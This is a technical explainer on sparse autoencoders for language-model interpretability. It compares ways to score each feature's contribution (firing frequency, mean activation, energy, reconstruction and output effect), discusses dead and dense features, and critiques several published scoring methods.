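# Measuring how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributes to model activations

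## Sparse autoencoders and what one feature adds

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one as a sum of a few learned directions, or features. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, use sparse autoencoders mostly on language models, where a single autoencoder can have millions of features. Almost all features are inactive on any given word, and some contribute far more than others over a whole dataset. Several scores exist for how much each feature contributes, but they measure different things and can rank the same features differently.

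### Activation vectors and neurons

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model has a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector, x. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, this vector has 2,304 entries at the main site between layers. Later layers compute from these numbers, and the last one predicts the next token.

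At some sites inside the network, each entry of x is the output of one neuron. Studying these neurons one at a time mostly fails to explain the vector, because many of them are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small one-layer model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. When this neuron is active, we can tell little from that alone about what the model has detected.

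The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A model is thought to represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activation vectors (a particular mixture of neurons) instead of its own neuron. The directions overlap, but this does little harm as long as only a few features are active at once. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still class this as a hypothesis, because polysemantic neurons can also arise when there are enough neurons for every feature. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case of polysemanticity without superposition, with one on/off neuron and four mutually exclusive features that each predict a different next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training to minimise the loss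 produces a polysemantic neuron.

Learned directions can detect properties of text that individual neurons don't. Arabic script made up 0.13% of that one-layer model's training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which one learned feature fired. When Bricken and colleagues searched every neuron's top twenty text examples for Arabic script, they found only one example, from a single neuron.

### The equations

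A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation vector as a fixed vector plus a weighted sum of directions:

x ≈ b + f_1(x) d_1 + f_2(x) d_2 + … + f_M(x) d_M

Here b is a bias and the vector d_i is the decoder direction of feature i. Both are the same for every token. The feature activation f_i(x) is a zero or positive number that varies from token to token and measures how strongly feature i fires.

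The number of features M is larger than the number of entries in x, often many times larger. By contrast, principal component analysis, the standard way of splitting data into directions, yields at most as many components as the vector has entries, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out. But with more directions than dimensions, infinitely many weighted sums can give the same x, and only the requirement that most weights be zero narrows the choice.

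Two steps produce the sum. The encoder computes the activations, and the decoder adds up the directions to give the reconstruction x̂:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder subtracts the bias b from its input, multiplies the result by a matrix W_enc with one row per feature, and adds an offset for each feature. ReLU then replaces negative values with zero, so a feature can be exactly off. The columns of the decoder matrix W_dec are the directions d_i, and b_dec is the bias b in the sum above.

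Training adjusts the matrices and offsets over a very large sample of activation vectors (8 billion, for Bricken and colleagues) to make the following loss small:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

The first term is the squared distance between the activation vector x and its reconstruction. The second penalizes using many features, and λ sets the weight of that penalty relative to the reconstruction error. Neither term depends on the language model's output, so an autoencoder can learn a feature that helps reconstruct x even if the model makes little use of it. A feature's contribution to the reconstruction and its effect on the output therefore need to be measured separately.

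The natural choice for S is the number of active features, but that count changes only in whole-number steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and ordinary gradient descent cannot reduce it. Researchers commonly use five workarounds.

- ReLU with an L1 penalty, the original recipe, sets S to the sum of the feature activations. This does push activations to zero, but it also makes the surviving ones too small, an effect known as shrinkage.
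- Gated autoencoders, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, split the encoder into one path that decides whether a feature fires and another that estimates how strongly. The penalty falls only on the deciding path.
- TopK keeps the k largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, with no penalty at all. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, used it to train autoencoders on GPT-4.
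- BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the n × k largest activations across a batch of n tokens, so that a token with more in it can have more features. One of their autoencoders used a single feature on some tokens and over 80 on others. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison across the batch.
- JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold. Values below it become zero and values above it pass through unchanged. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train it on the count of active features itself, using an estimate in place of the missing gradient.

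Barez and colleagues say the L1 version is now mainly a baseline. Gemma Scope 2, a large public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models, uses JumpReLU.

### Contribution, L0 and FVU

Feature i contributes the vector f_i(x) d_i to the reconstruction of an activation vector. Most training recipes fix each decoder direction d_i at length one, which makes the length of the contribution equal to the feature's activation, f_i(x). When the directions have other lengths, f_i(x) alone is a misleading measure of the contribution's size. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) therefore uses f_i(x) times the length of d_i as the feature's activation, then rescales the autoencoder so that every direction has length one.

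The contributions and the bias add up exactly to x̂, but this does not give each feature a definite share of the vector, for two reasons. The first is that the size of a contribution depends on the encoder as well as on x. Let x be (2, 1), let the bias be zero, and let the dictionary hold three directions, d_1 = (1, 0), d_2 = (0.6, 0.8) and d_3 = (0, 1). An encoder that sets f_1 and f_2 to 1.25 and f_3 to zero reconstructs x perfectly, and so does one that sets f_1 to 2, f_2 to zero and f_3 to 1. Both use two features, yet the contribution of feature 1 has length 1.25 in the first case and 2 in the second. The second reason is that feature directions can overlap. In the first encoding, the squared lengths of the two contributions sum to 3.125, while the squared length of x is 5. The remaining 1.875 comes from the angle between d_1 and d_2, so it can't be attributed to either feature alone.

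Two numbers describe how well a whole dictionary, the full set of features in one autoencoder, does its job. L0 is the average number of features active on a token. The fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU, measures accuracy:

FVU = (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average activation vector. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 is no better than answering with the average every time. Values near 0.1 are ordinary: for GPT-2 Small, with an L0 of about 32, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports results equivalent to an FVU of 0.13 for ReLU, 0.11 for TopK and 0.10 for BatchTopK.

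An autoencoder can have a low FVU and still reconstruct activations poorly. In some models, nearly all the variance lies along one direction, so reconstructing that direction accurately is enough for a low FVU. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained autoencoders on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

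### Putting the reconstruction back

Because the autoencoder's loss ignores the language model's output, researchers check the output separately. They replace x with x̂ as the model runs, let the remaining layers process it, and record how much the model's cross-entropy loss rises. Cross-entropy, the standard training loss for language models, is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. For TopK autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with 40 active features per token, *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports a rise of 0.339 with about 4,000 features in the dictionary, 0.235 with about 16,000 and 0.170 with about 65,000.

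Many papers convert the rise in loss into a percentage called the loss recovered. It is 100% if the reconstruction leaves the loss unchanged and 0% if it raises the loss as much as replacing x with zeros would. Replacing x with zeros damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction can score high. Gao and colleagues' largest autoencoder, which has 16 million features, recovers 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by this measure. Yet with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicts text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The part of x that the reconstruction leaves out is not assigned to any feature, so even a complete set of feature scores would not account for everything the model does with x.

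### Why people want one number per feature

The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely had 4,096 features. Gao and colleagues report that a later one from Anthropic had 34 million, of which 12 million were still firing. Nobody can inspect that many one by one. Even a single feature is complicated, since its activation varies from token to token and what it responds to can change with the strength of that activation. Arabic script accounts for 25% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature in the one-layer model is barely active, but 98% of those on which its activation is above 5. A score reduces this distribution to one number so that features can be ranked.

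The simplest use of the ranking is to choose which features to study. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a study of models that control robots, treats this choice as a separate problem from training the autoencoder and compares three activation-based rankings with a random pick from the features that fire. The score used to rank features can determine what a study finds. One ranking in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) was based on how often each feature fired on reasoning text compared with other text. Of the top 100 features, 96 responded significantly to particular tokens, and a closer look at the other four found no genuine reasoning features.

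Scores also help with pruning, the removal of unwanted features. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) switched off features that people had judged irrelevant to a classifier's task. In such work, researchers use the scores only to find candidates, and a person still decides which features to remove.

Other researchers compare whole datasets or dictionaries. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) subtracts each feature's frequency in one set of documents from its frequency in another and lists the largest differences, which can show, for example, how two models' answers differ. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) counts features in dictionaries of increasing size for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. The largest dictionary is 64 times the size of the smallest. It has 15.6 times as many features that fire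 more than once in 10,000 tokens, but only 4.35 times as many whose estimated effect on the output passes a fixed threshold. How much a bigger dictionary adds therefore depends heavily on the score used.

The most demanding use is finding circuits, the sets of connected features that produce a particular behaviour. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) describes estimating how much each feature affects the behaviour, keeping the features above a threshold, and then tracing the connections between them. The search in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) covered nearly 600,000 features, and switching them off one at a time would have needed a separate run of the model for each. A linear estimate gives approximate effects for all of them from two forward passes and one backward pass.

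### Four answers

The scores in use fall into four families: frequency, strength, reconstruction and effect on the output. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) computes versions of the first three on the same 1.31 million tokens, and Delisle and Tan use the fourth to rank features.

- Frequency is the fraction of tokens on which the feature fires.
- Strength is the size of the feature's activation, averaged either over the tokens where it fires or over the whole dataset.
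- Reconstruction is the rise in the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² when the feature's activation becomes zero and all the others stay as they were.
- Effect on output is the change in the language model's predictions, usually the rise in its cross-entropy loss, when the feature's activation becomes zero.

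## Counting how often a feature fires

The simplest of the four scores is firing frequency, also called density. Over a sample of N tokens it is

frequency of feature i = (number of tokens where f_i(x) > ε) / N

The threshold ε is usually zero, so any positive activation counts as firing. Bricken and colleagues define density this way, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) use the same rule in *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark of artificial activation vectors. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, use a fixed threshold that can be slightly above zero, such as 0.01 in one histogram.

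Measuring frequency takes almost no extra computation. The autoencoder already produces the activations, so we only need one comparison and one running count per feature, with no gradients and no second run of the language model. The result is a fraction without units, and rescaling a feature doesn't change it. For example, if we multiply a ReLU feature's encoder row and offset by 10 and divide its decoder direction by 10, its activations become ten times larger, but the reconstruction stays the same and the feature fires on the same tokens. This makes frequencies easier to compare across layers and models, where activation vectors can have very different lengths.

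How often a feature fires also limits how much of a dataset it can help reconstruct. A feature that fires on one token in 100,000 adds nothing to the reconstructions of the other 99,999, however strongly it fires on that one.

The frequencies of all the features in a dictionary add up to L0, so the average frequency is L0 divided by the number of features. For *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained TopK autoencoders with 50 active features per token on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The average frequency is therefore about 1 in 650 in their dictionaries of 32,768 features, and about 1 in 2,600 in those of 131,072. They measured the expected shift towards lower frequencies in the wider dictionaries. A feature that fires on one token in 1,000 is rarer than average in the narrow dictionary but more common than average in the wide one, so a frequency is hard to interpret without L0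 and the dictionary size.

In a TopK autoencoder, how often a feature fires also depends on the other features. A feature doesn't fire on a token if k others are more strongly activated there. After training, He et al. replace the TopK rule with a fixed threshold, so that whether a feature fires no longer depends on the others.

### Reading the histogram

Feature frequencies within one dictionary range over several powers of ten. Bricken and colleagues report typical frequencies of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million for theirs. On a linear axis, nearly every feature would fall into the first bar of a histogram, so researchers take the base-10 logarithm of each frequency and then count the features in each interval. A frequency of 0.001 becomes −3, and 0.00001 becomes −5. Features that never fired need a separate bar because their frequency is zero, which has no logarithm.

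Bricken and colleagues used these plots to see how many features the autoencoder had recovered and how rare the rarest were. As they enlarged their dictionaries, they kept finding more features, including rarer ones, which suggested that even their one-layer model had features they had not yet found.

Many of the histograms had two humps. In one run, the left hump was near a firing rate of 1 in 10 million and the right one near 1 in 100,000. The researchers reported informally that almost all the features in the right hump were interpretable and almost none in the left hump were. The humps often overlapped when the dictionary was large and the L1 penalty was strong. Separating them then also required each feature's bias and the dot product of its encoder and decoder vectors.

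### How many tokens a rare feature needs

The left end of the histogram is the hardest part to measure. If a feature fires on each token with probability p, independently of the other tokens, its count over N tokens averages Np, with a standard deviation of √(Np(1 − p)), or about √(Np) for small p. A feature with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 therefore fires about 10 times in a million tokens, give or take 3. The relative error is 1/√(Np), or about 30%. Reducing it to 10% takes 100 firings, which means 10 million tokens, and reducing it to 1% takes a billion tokens.

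Rare features can look dead. If a feature fires on a fraction p of tokens, the chance that it never fires in N tokens is about e^(−Np). A feature that fires on average once per 100,000 tokens therefore has a 37% chance of not firing in a sample of that size. In one analysis, Zhang and Wang filtered out dead features using a sample of only about 12,000 tokens. They point out that the expected count for a feature with this frequency is then 0.12, so it would look dead almost nine times in ten. A feature that hasn't fired in N tokens could still have a frequency as high as about 3/N, at the 95% confidence level.

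These formulas understate the uncertainty for real text, where firings come in runs. Suppose a feature for DNA sequences always fires on ten tokens in a row, and a million tokens contain one such run on average. The count is then 10, give or take 10. Taking only a few tokens from each text reduces the problem. Bricken and colleagues took ten per text for the 100-million-token sample they used to make their feature visualizations.

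### Dead and ultra-rare features

In Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary, 168 of the 4,096 features were dead: they never fired in 100 million tokens. Another 292 fired on less than one token in a million. The researchers left both groups, 11% of the dictionary, out of their later analyses. They thought the ultra-rare features were an artefact of training the autoencoder, and found that more of these features died with longer training. At four points during training, they also looked for features that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps, or about 100 million activation vectors, and reset them to match inputs that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly.

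Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, replicated the work on another one-layer model, and Bricken and colleagues published a summary of the replication alongside their paper. Nanda found no dead features, but more than half of the features in the dictionary each fired on less than one token in 10,000. The encoder vectors of these rare features nearly all pointed in the same direction, though their decoder vectors did not, and on one input 95% of the features fired together. They were close to being copies of a single detector, although they looked like separate features in the histogram. The same encoder direction appeared in autoencoders trained from other random seeds. When Nanda trained an autoencoder to be orthogonal to that direction, another cluster of ultra-rare features formed around a new direction.

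Features that never fire have since become less of a problem. Zhang and Wang ran 610 autoencoders of seven types on about 122,000 tokens and found almost none. But the share of "dead" features depends heavily on the definition. When features that fired on fewer than 1 in 1,000 tokens counted as dead, the median share was close to zero for Gated autoencoders and up to about 80% for some other types. A cutoff that high is a poor test of whether a feature has failed, because in a dictionary of 65,536 features with an L0 of 50, even the average firing frequency is below 1 in 1,000.

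He and colleagues used two rules of thumb as limits when training the Llama Scope autoencoders. They aimed for about 10% of features to be inactive over 100,000 tokens, with more allowed in larger dictionaries, and for less than 2% to fire on more than a tenth of tokens. They acknowledge that the 10% includes features that are merely very rare, as the 37% figure above would suggest.

A TopK autoencoder with these settings can't break the 2% limit. Its feature frequencies add up to 50, so fewer than 500 features, or 1.5% of the smaller dictionary and 0.4% of the larger one, can fire on more than a tenth of tokens. The limit does constrain the ReLU autoencoders that He and colleagues trained for comparison, which had around 150 active features per token.

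### Features that fire on a large share of tokens

Dense features are at the other end of the histogram. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) defines them as features with a frequency above 0.1. Zhang and Wang recorded the highest feature frequency in each of more than 600 autoencoders. The table gives the median of that maximum for five types of autoencoder, first over all the language models in their survey and then for one set trained on Pythia, a family of small open models. The last column gives the median L0 for each type.

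| Type of autoencoder | Highest frequency, all models | Highest frequency, Pythia | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.597 | 0.78 | 100 |
| BatchTopK | 0.749 | 0.92 | 49 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.990–0.999 | 0.98 | 354 |
| JumpReLU | 0.990–0.999 | 1.0 | 682 |
| Gated | 0.990–0.999 | 0.99 | 1,383 |

The differences between types are hard to interpret because L0 varies so much. In the median Gated autoencoder, L0 is about 17% of the dictionary size, so even the average feature is dense. Zhang and Wang think the high values for Gated and JumpReLU probably come from sparsity settings they carried over from other language models, not from the designs themselves. The maximum also describes only one feature. In a typical autoencoder, 0.02% to 0.04% of features fire on more than 90% of tokens, although 10.18% do in one JumpReLU autoencoder for Pythia.

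Researchers disagree about whether dense features mean anything. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find features that fire rarely, and the texts that activate a dense feature often have no obvious theme in common. He et al. warn that features which fire often are likely to be uninterpretable. If dense features are just by-products of training, it makes sense to remove them, and in 2025 Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith proposed an extra penalty to do this in JumpReLU autoencoders. But Sun et al., a group that also includes Rajamanoharan, argue that many dense features are real.

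In their main test, Sun and colleagues trained a TopK autoencoder on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and found the subspace that its dense features span. They then deleted that part of every activation vector and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new autoencoder learned almost no dense features, although it should have learned them again if the training procedure alone produced them. When they instead deleted the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense features, the new autoencoder still learned dense ones. They got the same result with 16,384 and with 32,768 features.

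By contrast, Nanda's ultra-rare features re-formed around a new direction. The tests differed, since Nanda constrained the autoencoder while Sun and colleagues changed the data, but the results suggest that ultra-rare features come from the training process and dense ones from something in the activation vectors. A dense feature still may not represent something the model uses. If the vectors vary a lot along some direction on most tokens, an autoencoder needs dense features to reconstruct them, whatever that direction means.

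Dense features also tend to come in opposed pairs. To measure this, Sun and colleagues compare feature i with every other feature j and take the largest value of a product:

s_i = max over j ≠ i of cos(e_i, e_j) × cos(d_i, d_j)

Here e_i is the encoder vector of feature i, d_i is its decoder direction, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The score is close to 1 if another feature's encoder and decoder vectors both point nearly opposite to those of feature i, since two cosines near −1 multiply to nearly 1. Two near-identical features would also score close to 1, but the researchers checked and found none. Most dense features, especially those with a frequency above 0.3, score above 0.9.

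This is probably because a feature activation can't be negative, so a quantity that varies in both directions along a line needs one feature for each direction. Each feature's frequency then understates how much the model's activations vary along that line. If one feature in a pair fires on 45% of tokens and the other fires on a different 40%, together they fire on 85% of tokens, but a ranking by frequency lists them separately at 45% and 40%.

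Sun and colleagues sort the dense features of Gemma 2 2B into six classes:

- Position features follow the distance from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text.
- Meaningful-word features, mostly in early layers, tend to separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words such as "the" and "in".
- Context-binding features, in the middle layers, stay active over long stretches of text and follow its current topic.
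- Nullspace features lie in directions that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts. They make up 40% of the dense features at layer 25.
- Alphabet features raise or lower the probability of all next tokens that begin with a given letter. They make up another 20% at layer 25.
- PCA features are an opposed pair along the direction in which activation vectors vary most.

The evidence for some classes is only a correlation. For example, a feature counts as a position feature if its direction has a rank correlation above 0.4 in absolute value with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text. For two classes, the researchers also intervened on the model. Removing the direction of one nullspace feature changed the entropy of the model's predictions (how spread out they are) far more than removing random directions did. The change shrank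 when the researchers froze the scaling factor in the model's normalization step, which suggests that the model uses this direction to adjust its confidence.

The context-binding features respond to different things in different texts. One pair at layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one side of a pair while it wrote a continuation, then used a second language model to judge which side's example phrases the continuation resembled. For the eleven pairs that responded best, the second model classified 2% to 5% of cases as unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. The pairs seem to mark whichever topic is current, although Sun and colleagues can't rule out a fixed but very abstract meaning.

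The six classes together cover less than half of the dense features, and the classification comes mainly from one language model, with one dictionary size per layer. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the remaining dense features are noisy mixtures of sparse ones. Their results are a good reason not to delete features just for being dense, but because most dense features are still unexplained, the fact that a feature fires often is not evidence that it matters.

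### Weak activations

The main objection to frequency is that it counts a token the same whether the feature is barely or strongly active on it. This matters because, in the one-layer model studied by Bricken and colleagues, weak firing often indicated something different from strong firing. Their Arabic feature, for instance, responded mostly to other text when it was barely active. When the researchers weighted each token by the feature's activation, most of the total came from Arabic text, so an unweighted count makes this feature look less specific than it is.

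The pattern held for other features too. An annotator scored 412 activation ranges from 162 features and neurons, without knowing which were which. For the features, stronger ranges fitted the overall interpretation better than weaker ones. This may be because the learned direction lies at a slight angle to the one the model uses, so unrelated inputs produce small activations.

Some weak activations that look like errors are correct. Bricken and colleagues compared their DNA feature with a simple check for strings of the letters A, T, C and G. The two often disagreed when the feature was weakly active. In all but two of the disagreements they show, the text indicated DNA but contained spaces or other characters that the check did not allow for.

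All of these results come from a ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty, trained on a very small model. TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders discard many weak activations, so frequency should be less misleading for them. He et al. make this point about both designs, but their interpretability scores don't test it, because they rated each feature from only its 20 strongest examples.

Raising the threshold to 5 would remove nearly all the non-Arabic tokens from the Arabic feature's count, but the score would then depend on the feature's scale, because rescaling the feature would change which tokens pass. A high threshold would also discard correct weak firings, such as those of the DNA feature. Among the tokens that pass, an activation of 6 would still count the same as one of 60.

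## Combining frequency and strength in one number

To take strength into account as well as frequency, researchers average a feature's activation, or some power of it, over the dataset. The simplest scores of this kind form one family:

M_p(i) = mean over all tokens of (f_i(x) ‖d_i‖)^p

Here ‖d_i‖ is the length of the decoder direction, so f_i(x) ‖d_i‖ is the length of the feature's contribution, which rescaling the feature doesn't change. The exponent p can be any positive number, and familiar scores correspond to particular values of it:

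- As p approaches 0, M_p approaches the firing frequency, because any positive number raised to a tiny power is close to 1, while zero stays at zero.
- At p = 1, M_p is the mean activation over the whole dataset.
- At p = 2, M_p is the energy, the mean squared length of the contribution.
- As p grows, the strongest activations dominate the average, and the p-th root of M_p approaches the largest single contribution in the dataset.

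Tokens on which the feature is inactive add nothing to the sum, so every member of the family splits into two factors:

M_p(i) = (frequency of i) × (average of (f_i(x) ‖d_i‖)^p over the tokens where i fires)

The exponent p sets how much strength counts relative to frequency. A feature that fires a tenth as often as another needs contributions 10^(1/p) times as strong to reach the same score. This factor is 100 at p = 0.5, 10 at p = 1 and about 3.2 at p = 2.

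Energy also depends on how much the strength varies, because the average of a squared quantity is its squared mean plus its variance. If two features have the same frequency and the same mean activation, the one whose activations vary more has more energy.

### Three features, three rankings

Suppose we run a sparse autoencoder on 1,000 tokens and compare three of its features, each with a decoder direction of length one. For simplicity, each feature has its own constant strength whenever it fires.

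| Feature | Tokens where it fires | Activation | Frequency | Mean activation | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| B | 10 | 8 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| C | 100 | 2.5 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

A ranks first by frequency, C by mean activation, and B by energy. More generally, A leads when the exponent p is below about 0.86, C leads between 0.86 and 1.98, and B leads above that. The data don't determine which exponent is right. Energy has the advantage of sharing units with the squared error that autoencoders are trained to reduce, but mean activation is just as easy to compute and less sensitive to a few extreme tokens.

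B's lead in energy also depends on a single firing. If B had fired nine times instead of ten, its energy would be 0.576 and C would rank first. A count of ten has a standard deviation of about three, so 1,000 tokens are far too few to rank these two features by energy.

Measures with higher exponents generally take more data to estimate. A rare feature's frequency is accurate to within about 10% after 100 independent firings. If its activations follow an exponential distribution, with many weak values and a few strong ones, the relative error after n firings is about √(2/n) for mean activation and √(6/n) for energy, so 10% accuracy takes about 200 and 600 firings respectively. The maximum depends on a single token and can only rise as the sample grows.

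Strength depends on the length of the input vector as well as on how well the input matches the feature. The encoder takes an inner product, so activations grow with the input's length, as Naihin and Stambler (2026) point out in *Size Doesn't Matter*. If the encoder's offsets are zero, doubling its input doubles every activation and quadruples its square. Tokens with long activation vectors therefore count more in the mean, and even more in the energy. Naihin and Stambler argue that the model doesn't use this length, because a normalization step discards it. They trained encoders that could learn how much to depend on length, and none learned to depend on it as much as a standard encoder does.

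### Scores that favour strong or steady features

Some published scores belong to this family, and others are modified versions of its members. In *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use such a score during training. They worry that in BatchTopK autoencoders, rare but very strong features crowd out frequent, moderate ones. Their variant, Sampled-SAE, scores every feature on each batch, keeps a pool of the K × ℓ highest-scoring features, and applies BatchTopK within that pool. K is the average number of active features per token, and ℓ controls the size of the pool.

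They compare four scores. In the formulas, z_b is the encoder's value for the feature on token b, before BatchTopK removes the small ones.

- L2 is the square root of the sum of z_b² over the batch.
- Squared L2 is the sum of z_b² plus a constant.
- Entropy is −Σ q_b log q_b, where q_b is z_b divided by the sum of the feature's values over the batch.
- Uniform gives every feature the same score, so the pool is a random draw.

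L2 and squared L2 always select the same pool, because Sampled-SAE uses only the order of the features, and squaring non-negative scores and adding a constant doesn't change that order. The probing results for L2 match, to the last digit, those for a score labelled "Leverage", which is apparently squared L2. L2 and squared L2 both rank features by energy, except that their formulas also count negative values, which a feature can have on tokens where it doesn't fire.

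Under Oozeer and colleagues' L2 formula, a feature that fires at 100 on 5% of tokens scores about three times as high as one that fires at 10 on half of them. The mean squared activation is 0.05 × 100² = 500 for the rare feature and 0.5 × 10² = 50 for the frequent one, and L2 takes the square root. Oozeer and colleagues expect L2 to favour consistent features and say that the frequent feature scores higher, which contradicts their formula. Both features have a mean activation of 5, so only an exponent below 1 would put the frequent one ahead.

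The entropy score has a similar problem. Oozeer and colleagues describe it as a way to find specialized features, which have low entropy because their activation is concentrated on few tokens. But the pool takes the highest-scoring features, so the rule as written keeps those that fire most evenly across tokens. A feature that fires equally strongly on n tokens has an entropy of log n, so in the example above, entropy ranks the features in the same order as frequency: A, C, B.

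The scores were tested on autoencoders trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, by checking how well simple classifiers could detect given concepts from a few features. With five features, accuracy was 85.1% for L2, 80.2% for ordinary BatchTopK, 78.7% for entropy and 78.0% for a random pool. With ten features, ordinary BatchTopK was ahead of L2, at 87.6% against 85.6%. Its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was also lower, at 0.025 against 0.047 for L2 and 0.308 for entropy. The comparison somewhat favors Sampled-SAE, because the figures for each score come from the pool size with the best accuracy.

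The L2 pools also produced two to three times as many features with a frequency above 0.1. A small pool has much the same effect, so this doesn't show that L2 prefers frequent features. If K active features per token come from a pool of K × ℓ, their average frequency within the batch is 1/ℓ, or 20% when ℓ is 5, whichever score selected them. If the pools are similar in every batch, those features are dense over the whole dataset. Oozeer and colleagues planned a more direct test on artificial data whose features varied in frequency and strength, but Sampled-SAE reconstructed those data poorly and they had not yet run the comparison. They found no evidence that the denser features were easier to interpret.

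Swift and Psounis (2026), in *Follow the Features*, want features that fire at a steady strength, because they expect a model to learn more easily from them. Their score is

importance of feature i = (mean activation × ‖d_i‖) / H_i

where H_i is the entropy of the feature's activations on the tokens where it fires. This entropy measures how much the strength varies, whereas the one in Sampled-SAE measures how evenly the activation spreads over tokens. If two features have the same frequency and mean activation, the more variable one has more energy but usually scores lower here. Swift and Psounis intend the mean to cover both frequency and strength. An appendix, however, describes a mean of the positive activations, and if that leaves out the zeros, frequency plays no part in the score.

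Dividing by this kind of entropy makes the ranking depend on the units. For normally distributed activations with standard deviation σ, the entropy is ½ ln(2πeσ²). Two features with standard deviations of 1 and 10 have entropies of about 1.4 and 3.7, so if their means are equal, the feature with the smaller standard deviation scores 2.6 times as high. If we multiply all activations by 100, the entropies become 6.0 and 8.3, and the same feature scores only 1.4 times as high.

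The entropy is also negative when σ is below about 0.24. Swift and Psounis handle this by setting a minimum for the divisor. Their first pass uses a minimum of 10⁻⁸, which would put any such feature at the top of the list unless its mean activation were tiny. They then recalculate the entropy for the top 1,000 features, using a minimum of 0.01.

Swift and Psounis use the score to choose training data for language models. They take the four top-ranked features in a dataset, add a fifth at random for variety, and select the 100 training examples in which these five are most active at the last token. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on these examples won 2.24% of comparisons against a reference model, compared with 1.96% when the score left out entropy and 1.45% when the examples were chosen at random. The evaluation has only 300 prompts, so the gap between the scores with and without entropy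 is less than one prompt. In two larger experiments, the method did better than two established ways of selecting data on one pair of model and dataset, and worse than both on the other. Swift and Psounis didn't try ranking features by frequency or energy, so the results provide little evidence about whether their formula is better than a simpler one.

The top four features were the same for both datasets. The descriptions available for three of them mention the possessive *'s*, numbers after quotes, and quotation marks followed by numbers. Swift and Psounis warn that these descriptions are mostly unverified. If they are roughly right, the score picked out features for common patterns in written text rather than for the content of the instructions.

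### Scores for one concept

To find the features for a particular concept, a score has to discount those that are active everywhere. Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, do this by subtraction. They work with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, and want to remove an object or a style from what it can draw. For each step of image generation, they compute

score of feature i = (share of i on images of the concept) − (share of i on other images)

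where the share of a feature is its mean activation divided by the sum of the mean activations of all features. A feature with the same share on both sets of images scores zero, however active it is.

The score is a difference, not a ratio, so it still favours features with a lot of activation. Suppose one feature has a 10% share on pictures of dogs and 9% on other pictures, while another has 0.5% on pictures of dogs and 0% on others. The first scores 0.01 and the second 0.005, although only the second is specific to dogs.

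Cywiński and Deja found that most scores were close to zero and only a few features scored much higher. With an average of 1.9 features per object, a simple classifier recognized the objects with high accuracy at most steps. With the same number of randomly chosen features, it was less accurate but still clearly better than guessing.

The method removes concepts by multiplying the selected activations by a negative number. On a benchmark that averages successful removal with the preservation of everything else, it scored 97.9% for styles, the best of ten methods, and 83.7% for objects, second to a method that scored 94.3%. These results depend on the whole procedure, including how strongly it suppresses the selected features, so they don't isolate the effect of the score used to select them.

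A comparison by Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, comes closer. Baker applies the same formula only to the part of each image that shows the object, to exclude the background. A classifier then determines how many of the top features to keep. The table gives the average of two rates for 20 objects: how often the target object disappeared and how often other objects survived. "Automatic" means a classifier also set the suppression strength without generating images, and "searched" means Baker tried several strengths and kept the best.

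| Method | Automatic strength | Searched strength |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the whole image (SAeUron) | 0.850 | 0.960 |
| Score on the object only (ESSI) | 0.833 | 0.911 |

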